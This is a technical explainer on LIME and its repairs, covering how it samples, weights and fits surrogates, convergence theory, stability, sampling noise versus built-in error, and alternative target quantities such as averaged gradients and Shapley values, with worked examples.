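# Improving local explanation methods by repairing the flaws of LIME

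## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, explains individual predictions of machine learning models. It alters an input many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited it by January 2025.

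A local explanation scores each part of one input by how far it pushed the model's output up or down. For example, a bank's model may refuse thousands of applicants for different reasons, and a local explanation covers just one of those refusals. A feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may hardly matter for that one. The model being explained is called the target model, and the input whose prediction is being explained is called the instance. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it sends inputs to the target model and reads the outputs without using the model's internal workings, so the same procedure works on a random forest or a neural network.

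Ribeiro and colleagues had two kinds of user in mind: people who must act on a prediction, and people who build models and want to catch one that is right for bad reasons. In their opening example for the first kind, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, which a doctor can compare with medical knowledge. For the second kind, they used a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". They also deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. Of 27 students with graduate training in machine learning, 10 trusted this classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and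 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students judged the same photographs both times, so a second look may account for some of the shift.

### The four steps

LIME first divides the instance into interpretable features, which are units a person can recognise, such as words or image patches. The target model may use different inputs. For example, a text classifier may run on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret, while the explanation still refers to words.

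LIME then generates altered inputs. Each one starts as a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which interpretable features to keep and which to remove. The mask for the instance being explained is all ones. The original algorithm randomly picks how many features to keep, then which ones. LIME turns each mask back into a real input and queries the target model once for its output.

Third, it weights every altered input by its closeness to the instance, so that small alterations count for more than large ones. Finally it fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the target model's output from the mask alone. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

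ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the instance, f is the target model, ξ(x) is the explanation, and g is a surrogate from the family G. For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one chosen class. Each altered input z has a mask z′ and a weight πₓ(z). The weight shrinks as the distance D(x, z) grows, and the kernel width σ controls how fast. L is the weighted sum of the surrogate's squared errors over all the altered inputs, and Ω(g) penalizes complicated surrogates.

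In nearly all uses, g is the linear function g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d, with one coefficient for each of the d interpretable features. A positive coefficient means keeping the feature raises the output. Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to zero when at most K coefficients are nonzero and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Solving that problem exactly is intractable, so they first select K features with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit those features' coefficients by least squares.

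The public software differs slightly from this. According to its documentation, it adds features one at a time when the user wants six or fewer, picks those with the largest weights when the user wants more, and fits the final surrogate by ridge regression. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the loss, which pulls every coefficient towards zero. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) found that the default λ = 1 makes virtually no difference with 5,000 altered inputs, unless the kernel width is small enough to bring most of the inputs' weights close to zero.

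### Tables, images and text

The formula is the same for every kind of data, but the first three steps are not. These are the package's defaults:

| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | The range a column's value falls in | A segment of similar, adjoining pixels | A distinct word |
| Effect of a 0 in the mask | The value moves to another range | A reference value covers the segment | Every occurrence of the word disappears |
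| Altered inputs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance from the instance | Euclidean | Cosine | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75√d | 0.25 | 25 |

LIME's sampling procedure is most complicated for tables. It divides each numerical column at its quartiles into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the training data. To create an altered row, it picks a random bin for each column, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges, with the mean and spread of the training data in that bin. The mask records a 1 for each column where the chosen bin is the one containing the original instance's value. LIME draws each column separately, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that two columns may therefore be highly correlated in the data but not in the altered rows.

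Some arithmetic on these defaults is useful later. A column keeps its bin in one draw out of four, so the average altered row has changed three quarters of its columns. With ten columns, the chance of keeping all ten bins is about one in a million, and a sample of 5,000 will almost never contain a second row from the instance's own box. The weights do little to compensate. In the package the weight of a row is exp(−k/2ν²), where k is the number of columns whose bin has changed and ν is the kernel width. At the default width, a row that has changed every single bin still has a weight of 0.41, against 1 for the instance. (Garreau and von Luxburg print the default as √(0.75d), which is about 15 per cent wider than the 0.75√d of the documentation and the code.)

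For images and text, the mask fully determines the altered input. LIME covers missing image segments with a reference value, which was grey in the original paper; Knab and colleagues give the mean pixel intensity as an example. In text, it deletes the missing words, or replaces them with a placeholder if the user wants separate scores for each occurrence of a word. For a table, the mask specifies only that a value is in another bin, so LIME must also draw a number from inside the bin. In *bLIMEy*, Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) identify this extra draw as a source of randomness that earlier critics of LIME had noticed but not traced.

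LIME's documentation gives the kernel width for text as 25, while Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, give it as 0.25. The two values differ only in units, because the text code multiplies cosine distances by 100 before it applies the kernel.

### A worked example

Suppose a spam filter gives the two-word message "free prize" a spam probability of 0.90. Each word is one interpretable feature, so there are only four masks, and LIME can query them all. The outputs below are invented, as is the weighting rule, which halves the weight for each deleted word.

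| Message | Mask (free, prize) | Output of the filter | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| free prize | 1, 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| prize | 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| free | 1, 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| (empty) | 0, 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Leave out the ridge penalty for the moment. Because deleting one word halves the weight whether or not the other is there, the weighted fit reduces to a difference between two weighted averages. With "prize" kept, the average output is (1 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60) / 1.5 = 0.80. With "prize" deleted it is (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.18) / 0.75 = 0.26. The coefficient of "prize" is the difference, 0.54. The same sum for "free" gives 0.70 − 0.46 = 0.24, and the intercept comes out at 0.10:

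g = 0.10 + 0.24 × free + 0.54 × prize

In LIME's explanation, both words would push the message towards spam, "prize" more than twice as strongly as "free". The surrogate is slightly off on all four messages. For example, it gives the full message 0.88 where the filter gives 0.90, and the empty one 0.10 where the filter gives 0.18. These errors arise because deleting "prize" lowers the filter's output by 0.60 when "free" is present and by 0.42 when it is absent, but a linear surrogate can give "prize" only one score. That score is 0.54 here, and it depends on how the four messages are weighted. Equal weights would give 0.51, while weights that drop very steeply would bring the score close to 0.60.

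The scores also depend on which altered inputs LIME happens to draw. A run that missed the empty message would fit the other three exactly and give scores of 0.60 and 0.30. With so few altered inputs, the ridge penalty is no longer harmless, and λ = 1 would cut both scores to a third, 0.18 and 0.08.

### Local fidelity and stability

Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's on a stated set of inputs near the instance. The usual measure is R², which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, define as

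R² = 1 − Σ(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ(f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the target model's average output on the set. A perfect match scores 1, a surrogate no better than the constant f̄ scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. The spam surrogate scores 0.97 on its four messages, or 0.98 if each message counts according to its weight.

A surrogate's measured fidelity can depend on which points are used to test it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on a toy problem with two features and fitted a logistic surrogate around each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary. The mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.0536 on fresh points from the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as large, on the points closest to the instance. Burger fitted these surrogates without LIME's distance weights, so the figures do not apply directly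 to LIME, but any score averaged over a neighbourhood can hide a poor match at its centre. High fidelity also does not make a surrogate's predictions correct, since a perfectly faithful surrogate reproduces all of the target model's mistakes.

Stability is how little an explanation changes, and the term covers two tests. The first reruns the method on the same instance with new random draws. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* scores this by the average cosine similarity between all pairs of runs. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of coefficients and ignores their overall size. Applied work now includes such reruns. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which uses LIME for fault detection in energy systems, repeats each explanation ten times and measures how far the coefficients deviate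 from their mean.

The second test, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos call regularity, checks whether nearly identical inputs get similar explanations. They measure it by averaging the cosine similarity between an instance's explanation and those of its nearest neighbours in the data. LIME can pass one test and fail the other. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with enough altered inputs, LIME's scores for tabular data settle on fixed values that depend only on which bins the instance falls in. Two applicants in the same bins then get the same explanation, however much they differ within those bins, while two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar may get quite different explanations if a bin edge falls between them.

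Many studies compare only the top few features, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. If two runs each return five words and three are the same, the index is 3/7, or 0.43. The index ignores order, size and sign, so two runs that return the same five words with opposite signs still score 1. Neither kind of stability shows that an explanation is correct. A method that returned the same scores whatever the model did would be perfectly stable, and some of LIME's own errors remain however many altered inputs it uses.

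### The repairs and the choices behind them

Researchers have been patching LIME almost since it appeared. The survey by Knab and colleagues tabulates 48 related techniques and sorts them in two ways. One is by the part of the method they change, for which the survey uses a four-step pipeline: feature generation, sample generation, feature attribution (the weighting and the fit together) and explanation representation, meaning how the user sees the result. The other is by the problem they address, in five classes:

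| Problem | What goes wrong | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The altered inputs do not represent the target model's behaviour around the instance | 11 |
| Fidelity | The surrogate does not capture what the target model does | 23 |
| Interpretability | Users cannot readily make sense of the explanation, or its form does not suit the data | 13 |
| Stability | Scores change between runs or after tiny changes to the input | 20 |
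| Efficiency | Explanations take too long to produce | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 48 because many techniques address two problems, most often stability and fidelity. They show how much work each problem has received, but not how well the techniques have worked, since many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, the survey notes that spending more time on an explanation can make it more stable.

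Sokol and colleagues argue that LIME is just one way to assemble a surrogate explainer from interchangeable parts, and that a designer should choose each part for the task at hand. *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes a related complaint, that LIME's results depend on heuristic choices such as the sampling distribution and the definition of the neighbourhood. A designer who wants to make those choices deliberately faces them in roughly this order:

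1. What number the explanation should report for each feature if queries were unlimited. LIME never states this; it follows from the other settings.
2. Which interpretable features to score.
3. How to alter the input, and what to put in place of a missing feature.
4. How close to the instance the altered inputs should stay.
5. How many queries to make, and which ones.
6. Which simple model to fit: a linear one, a set of rules, a tree, or a formula with terms for features acting together.
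7. How to test whether the result is better than what it replaces.

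## Separating sampling noise from errors built into the method

When an explanation from LIME looks wrong, the first thing to find out is whether more queries would improve it. If the designer knew the right score for a feature, the error of a single run would split into two parts:

error of one run = (score from the run − target quantity) + (target quantity − right score)

The error in a LIME score can be split in two by considering the score LIME would return with unlimited queries. Sampling noise is the difference between the actual score and that one, and it shrinks as the number of queries grows. Built-in error comes from the method's own settings and remains however many queries LIME makes.

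Designers can always measure LIME's sampling noise, even though they seldom know the right score. A simple test is to run LIME ten times with different random seeds, then ten more times with four times as many altered inputs per run. Sampling noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs, so the spread of the scores should roughly halve. If the average score hardly changes between the two batches and still looks wrong, adding more altered inputs won't correct it.

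### What the scores settle on

This test relies on the scores converging to fixed values as the number of samples grows, which the Garreau and von Luxburg theorem mentioned earlier guarantees for tabular LIME. Let β̂ be the vector of coefficients from a run on n altered rows. For any target model with bounded outputs, there is a fixed vector β such that, for any distance ε > 0 and any probability below 1, β̂ is within ε of β with at least that probability once n is large enough.

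The proof starts from the fact that LIME's last step, without the ridge penalty, is a weighted least-squares fit with an exact solution:

β̂ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Z has one row for each altered input, with a 1 for the intercept followed by the mask. W holds the weights on its diagonal, and y lists the target model's outputs. Dividing both ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by n leaves the solution unchanged and makes every entry an average over n independent draws. By the law of large numbers, these averages approach their expected values, Σ and Γ. Garreau and von Luxburg show that Σ has an inverse and compute it by hand, which gives β = Σ⁻¹Γ. The rest of the proof bounds how far the averages can differ from Σ and Γ at a given n.

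The result is simplest when the kernel width is large and every altered row has nearly the same weight. With p bins per column, the score of column j is then

β_j = p/(p−1) · (E[f | same bin as the instance] − E[f])

E[f] is the target model's average output over all altered rows, and the other term is its average over the rows where column j kept its bin. One row in p kept the bin, and these rows also count towards E[f]. Multiplying by p/(p−1) corrects for this overlap, so the score is the average output when column j keeps its bin minus the average output when it leaves, while all the other columns vary at random.

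The same interpretation holds for smaller kernel widths if the averages are weighted. At the default width with ten columns, each changed column multiplies a row's weight by about 0.91, so unweighted averages are a good approximation.

As a check, suppose the target model returns 1 when column j is in the instance's bin and 0 otherwise, with p = 4. The average output is 1 among rows where column j stays in that bin and 1/4 overall, so β_j = 4/3 · (1 − 1/4) = 1. For any other column, both averages are 1/4, so the score is 0. The explanation correctly gives weight only to column j, since the model uses no other column.

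A slightly harder model shows both kinds of error. Suppose it returns 1 only when two particular columns are both in the instance's bins, and all rows count equally. The model then returns 1 for one in 16 of the altered rows, and for one in four of those where the first column kept its bin. The formula gives that column a score of 4/3 · (1/4 − 1/16) = 0.25, and the second column gets the same. With LIME's default 5,000 rows, the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.009, and 20,000 rows would reduce that to about 0.005. The average score would still be 0.25. But starting from the instance, moving either column out of its bin drops the model's output from 1 to 0, and the surrogate predicts 0.44 for the instance instead of 1.

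That last mismatch also occurs in practice. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) built two methods that force the surrogate to reproduce the target model's output at the instance. LIME lacks this constraint, and in their tests it systematically missed that output. They also measured how far the target model's output strays from its value at the instance among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to the instance. Both methods beat LIME on this measure across different numbers of samples, numbers of features and neighbourhood sizes. However, the methods are designed to do well on this measure, and LIME sometimes matched the target model more closely across the neighbourhood as a whole.

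### What LIME gets right

The formula for β also shows that LIME has some good properties, at least once the noise is gone.

If a target model is the sum of two models, its limiting explanation is the sum of theirs, because the model enters the formula only through averages of its outputs. A random forest is an average of trees, so a method for working out LIME's explanation of one tree also works for the forest. It also follows that two models with nearly equal outputs get similar explanations. This guarantee is loose, since with ten columns at the default width, a difference of 0.01 in the outputs could shift the explanation by about 0.14.

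Apart from sampling noise, features that the target model never uses get a score of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a model of wine quality that ignored six of its columns, and their scores scattered around zero. This suggests that a designer can easily measure the noise by adding a column that the target model never reads and seeing how far its score is from zero. Real features with scores of about that size are hard to tell from noise.

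Linear models get sensible explanations too. If the target model multiplies column j by λ_j, then

β_j = λ_j · (average value in the instance's bin − average value across the other bins)

where the averages are over the values that LIME draws. The score is proportional to the model's own coefficient, and the kernel width drops out entirely. The bracket can come to zero for a column that matters, which is a fault of the bins.

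The surrogate can fit badly even here. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), an earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, found that the scores for a linear model are proportional to its gradient, but that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero. The surrogate's inputs indicate only whether a value is inside a bin, so it can't follow a slope within the bin.

### Where the theory is weak

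The theorem leaves out regularisation, which has little effect at the default settings. When Garreau and von Luxburg raised the penalty from 1 to 1,000 with 5,000 rows, the coefficients shrank visibly towards zero and no longer matched the formula. At small kernel widths, the rows' total weight is too small to outweigh even the default penalty, so the average score will drift as the number of queries grows. Neither pure noise nor a fixed built-in error would produce this drift.

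The theorem also does not cover feature selection. If LIME first picks the best five features and then fits only those, a small change in the sample can swap one feature for another, which may change the scores of the rest. The theorem does not cover instances outside the range of the training data either.

The biggest weakness is the number of rows the theorem asks for. The larger of its two conditions is

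n ≥ 2¹⁵ · C² · d⁷ · p⁸ · e^(2/ν²) · log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) · ε²)

where C is the largest output of the target model in absolute value, d the number of columns, ν the kernel width, η the allowed chance of failure, and c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · e^(−1/(2ν²)). For a probability model with ten columns at the default settings, keeping the total error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take more than 10²⁰ queries. Small kernels make it worse still, since c falls towards 1/p and the formula divides by its 4d-th power. Garreau and von Luxburg themselves consider the bound hard to use for kernel widths below 1 with more than ten columns.

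These are worst-case figures. In the paper's experiments with 10 and 20 columns, the results of 100 repeated runs clustered around the predicted values with only 5,000 rows per run. The theorem is good evidence about the values LIME converges to, but not about how many queries a real explanation needs.

### Images and text

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved a matching theorem for images, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* did the same for text. The main differences come from how LIME draws its masks:

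| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How LIME draws a mask | Each column keeps its bin with probability 1/p | Each segment stays with probability 1/2 | It picks how many words to delete, then which |
| Score at a large kernel width | Average output with the column in its bin, minus the average with it elsewhere | Average output with the segment visible, minus the average with it covered | Roughly proportional to the average output with the word present, minus the typical average for other words |
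| Score for a linear model | Coefficient × (mean of the instance's bin − mean of the other bins) | Sum over the segment's pixels of coefficient × (pixel − reference value) | About 1.36 × coefficient × TF-IDF value |
| How the sample bound grows | d⁷ · e^(2/ν²) / c^(4d) | d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) | d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) |

Text needs a different comparison because the masks are not independent from word to word. An altered text that still contains "good" is more likely to have lost few words, so a plain comparison of texts with and without "good" would partly measure the effect of text length. Subtracting the average for the other words removes most of this effect. The linear result for text is also only approximate. TF-IDF gives a high value to words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere, and the version studied in the analysis of LIME rescales each document's vector of values to a fixed length,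 so deleting one word raises the values of all the others.

At the default kernel width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ for images and 3 × 10⁶⁹ for text, so these bounds are too large to use as sample sizes. The formulas still predict LIME's behaviour well. For example, 100 runs of LIME with default settings on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words agreed with the predicted scores.

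Both analyses checked LIME on models simple enough for a person to know the correct explanation. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui used a detector that returns 1 when every pixel of a fixed shape is bright. If the shape lies within one segment, that segment gets a score of 1 and the rest get 0. If it spans k segments, each of those gets about 1/2^(k−1). Only segments containing part of the shape get nonzero scores, but the size of those scores depends on where the segment boundaries fall. If even a small part of the shape crosses into a second segment, the first segment's score drops by about half.

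The text example was a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a large kernel width, the theory gives a coefficient of about 0.7 for "food" and about 0.2 for each of the other two words. That ranking is reasonable, since "food" alone is enough for the model to return 1. But in a review that contains all three words, deleting only "food" would not change the output.

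Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for smooth models, LIME's scores resemble integrated gradients summed over each segment. The integrated gradients method averages the model's gradient along a straight path from a reference image to the instance, then multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. On small images and a network with one hidden layer, the two methods' top five segments had a Jaccard index of 0.99. The index fell to 0.71 for a 12-layer network and to 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, on bigger photographs, where random choice would give about 0.05. The resemblance does not hold for models with no useful gradient, such as random forests.

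### Two early studies of instability

Researchers noticed LIME's instability before they had a theory to explain it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) distinguished three sources of variation: random sampling for a single instance, settings such as sample size and sampling distance, and differences between instances in how credible the explanations make the model look.

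Their main experiment used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions using the first three features, and within each region a different set of three features decided the label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, recording the top three features each time. The chosen features varied between runs because of sampling noise. But LIME also kept choosing the features that separate the regions over the ones that matter inside them, especially in three of the six regions. In one of these three, LIME found the right local features when the sampling distance was reduced tenfold. Taking more samples at the original distance would only have made it choose the wrong features more consistently. *Regional Explanations* reports the same difficulty with another model that follows different rules in different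 regions.

The "right" features in this experiment come from the rule that labelled the data, but LIME was explaining a forest trained on those labels. If the forest learned the local rules poorly, some of the mismatch came from the forest rather than from LIME.

The third source that Zhang and colleagues identify is harder to count as a flaw in LIME. They trained a text classifier to tell posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, with 92 per cent accuracy. For one post, LIME consistently chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" across runs; for another, it chose mostly uninformative words. The classifier may have relied on those uninformative words, in which case LIME's explanation was correct. They judged LIME trustworthy on a model that imitated COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending. Their evidence was partly that LIME picked the same five features across 50 runs and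 for two different defendants, which shows only that the noise was low.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, looked at nearly identical inputs instead of repeated runs. They measured the worst change in the explanation e relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

In a two-dimensional example, LIME's explanations were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. Adding a little random noise to an image of a handwritten digit barely changed the classifier's confidence but sometimes changed LIME's explanation dramatically. LIME was the most sensitive of the methods compared.

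This measure mixes sampling noise with error built into the method. If LIME draws fresh samples at x and x′, the two explanations will differ even when their large-sample limits are the same, and dividing by a small distance magnifies the difference. Averaging many runs at each point would separate the noise from the built-in error. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that bin edges may explain part of the effect in tabular data, and averaging would not remove that part.

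Some of the sensitivity may also come from the target model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved that for a version of LIME with continuous inputs, L is at most the target model's largest gradient divided by twice the standard deviation of the perturbations. Steeper models and smaller neighbourhoods therefore weaken the guarantee. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion for SHAP and other methods, finding that explanations tend to be more stable when the model is locally smooth.

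Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model may want to see every erratic influence on its output, while someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that hold across the neighbourhood.

### Why fixing the random seed does not remove noise

Fixing LIME's random seed is the easiest way to make it return the same explanation twice, which is useful for audits and for finding bugs. But the explanation is still one draw from the same distribution, so fixing the seed does not bring it closer to the target quantity. A fixed seed only hides the other explanations LIME could have given. Someone who chooses the seed can also try many and report the most convenient explanation.

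Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, shows that using the same random seed can hide LIME's sampling noise. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then replaced exact ages in the model's input with coarser groups, in six different ways. With the same seed before and after the change, LIME's feature rankings looked very stable, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.986. Two runs on the unchanged data with different seeds agreed less well, at 0.944. LIME's score for age changed in all six cases, but only two of those changes were larger than the differences between ordinary reruns.

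Using the same seed is still the right way to compare two settings, because much of the noise then cancels out of the difference. Patel recommends reporting that difference next to the variation between seeds. For a single explanation, the equivalent is to run several seeds and report the average and the spread.

If the target model is itself random, for example because a designer draws it from a set of plausible models, rerunning everything mixes in another kind of variation. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits the total with a standard identity:

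total variance = variance of the average explanation across models + average variance between runs on the same model

Measuring LIME's sampling noise separately from the error built into the method takes several runs on each model, because a single run gives only their total. More queries per run would reduce the sampling noise but not the built-in error.

### From symptom to design step

Several of the faults below can produce the same symptom, so the table gives the first place to look.

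| Symptom | Likely cause | Design step |
|---|---|---|
| Scores vary between seeds, and the spread halves with four times the queries | Sampling noise | Number and choice of queries |
| The average score grows steadily as queries increase | A ridge penalty too strong for the total weight | Fitting the simple model |
| Scores agree between seeds, but the surrogate misses the output at the instance | Features that act together, which a linear surrogate cannot represent | Choice of simple model |
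| Averaged scores jump between two nearly identical rows | A bin edge between them, or a steep target model | Choice of features |
| A column the model clearly uses scores near zero in every run | Bins whose effects cancel | Choice of features |
| An image segment that matters scores near zero in every run | A reference value too close to the original pixels | How to alter the input |
| Steady scores favour features that matter elsewhere, or change sign with the kernel width | A neighbourhood of the wrong size | Closeness to the instance |
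| Scores are steady and match the formula, but do not answer the user's question | The wrong target quantity | What the explanation measures |

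## Deciding what the explanation should measure

LIME's bins, sampling and kernel width determine its target quantity, which is the score it would return with unlimited queries. Repairing any of these may therefore also change what the scores measure. If the new scores differ from the old ones, they may contain less error, or they may measure something else. The designer cannot tell which without first stating the target.

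Statisticians call the quantity that would answer a question the estimand, and the procedure that approximates it from data the estimator. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that research on language models often leaves the estimand unstated, so researchers use evidence for one claim to support another. For example, they may show that they can read a concept from a model's internal activations, then conclude that changing those activations would control the model's behaviour. LIME's score is a difference between averages over many altered inputs, but a user can similarly misread it as the effect of changing one feature of the input being explained.

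*On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compares six methods that all generate inputs around an instance and fit a simple model to them. LIME samples around the instance itself, while GSLS samples around the nearest point that the target model classifies differently. PALEX replaces random subsets of the instance's features with values from the training data. For one randomly picked person in a census dataset, LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same random forest's prediction.

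Explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods that measure different quantities can disagree even when neither has any error, so the low correlation does not show that any of the methods was wrong.

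Poyiadzi and colleagues think researchers have proposed solutions before defining the problem. In their example, a bank's model refuses a customer credit. The customer may want to know how their application differs from similar ones that the model accepted, while a regulator may be looking for signs of discrimination. The two need different information about the same model.

### Four candidate quantities

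Most local explanations report something close to one of four numbers. They already differ for a model with a single feature, such as f(x) = x³ at the instance x = 1:

| Target quantity | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the instance | The slope 3x² at x = 1 | 3 |
| Averaged gradient | The average slope when Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 moves x | 3.75 |
| Replacement effect | f(1) − f(0), with 0 as the reference value | 1 |
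| Shapley value | The same as the replacement effect when there is only one feature | 1 |

For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, adding zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an average gradient of 3 × (1² + 0.5²) = 3.75, because the average of a squared random number is its squared mean plus its variance. Increasing the standard deviation to 1 raises the average gradient to 6. The replacement effect depends on the reference value instead, and is 2 when the reference is −1.

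Tabular LIME measures something different again. If the training values follow a standard normal distribution, x = 1 falls in the top of LIME's four quartile bins, where the model's average output over LIME's draws is about 3.3. The average in the other three bins is about −1.1, so LIME's score settles at the difference, about 4.4. Each of these scores correctly measures a different property of x³, so more queries would not make them agree.

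Gradients and replacement effects also have different units. A gradient is the change in output per unit of the feature, so recording income in thousands of dollars rather than dollars multiplies its gradient by 1,000. A replacement effect is an amount of output, so it would not change. Ranking age against income by gradient therefore makes sense only after the designer has put both features on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation.

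### Why a linear fit averages the gradient

The gradient at a single point can be misleading if the model's output is jagged. SmoothGrad, a method for neural networks, instead averages the gradient over random points near the instance. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the model's gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proved that a simplified version of LIME estimates the same average gradient.

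This version, C-LIME, is for continuous features. It uses no bins or ridge penalty, and it draws altered inputs from a Gaussian distribution centred on the instance. Since most draws already fall close to the instance, it weights them all equally.

With one feature, C-LIME looks for the line wa + b that minimises

E[(f(a) − wa − b)²], with a drawn from N(x, σ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − wx. Putting this into the condition for w gives the usual regression slope:

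w = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

The last step uses a property of the Gaussian density p, that its own slope is p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ². Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the density to the model:

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a) p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = σ² E[f′(a)]

The boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero faster than any ordinary model's output grows. Dividing by σ² leaves w = E[f′(a)], the averaged gradient. For x³ at x = 1 with σ = 0.5, the covariance is 0.9375. Dividing it by 0.25 gives 3.75, as in the table. With several features, the same argument gives w = Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

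The equality between C-LIME and SmoothGrad requires a model without jumps. A random forest's output is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad would return zero. C-LIME's slope still reflects the jumps. For a model that switches from 0 to 1 exactly at the instance, C-LIME gives a slope of about 0.80 with σ = 0.5. So for tree models, the target is best stated as the slope of the fitted line.

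A ridge penalty also changes the target. If C-LIME adds λw² to the average squared error, the slope becomes cov(a, f(a))/(σ² + λ). In the cubic example, λ = 1 would cut the slope from 3.75 to 0.75. LIME's default λ = 1 has a far weaker effect because the software adds the penalty to a sum over thousands of rows rather than to an average.

In the paper's experiments on small neural networks with 2 to 15 input features, C-LIME and SmoothGrad gave nearly the same explanations with as few as 100 altered inputs. SmoothGrad's explanations stabilized with fewer samples, which is consistent with the theory. Its bound on the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME's has an additional factor equal to the number of features. SmoothGrad is therefore more efficient when gradients are available, but C-LIME doesn't need them.

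### The Shapley value

When features work together, their separate replacement effects may not add up to the effect of replacing them all. The spam filter from the earlier example gave "free prize" a spam probability of 0.90, "prize" alone 0.60, "free" alone 0.30 and the empty message 0.18. Deleting "free" lowers the output by 0.30 and deleting "prize" lowers it by 0.60. These effects add up to 0.90, but deleting both words lowers the output by only 0.72. In other models the sum is too small. If either of two words is enough to trigger the filter, deleting just one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

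The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members, avoids this by considering every order in which the features could arrive. Each feature's score is the average change in output when it joins the ones already there. For d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

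Here S is a set of features already present, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two words can be added in two orders. "Free" adds 0.12 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.21. "Prize" adds 0.42 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, which gives 0.51. The two values add up to 0.72, the full difference in the model's output between the message and an empty one.

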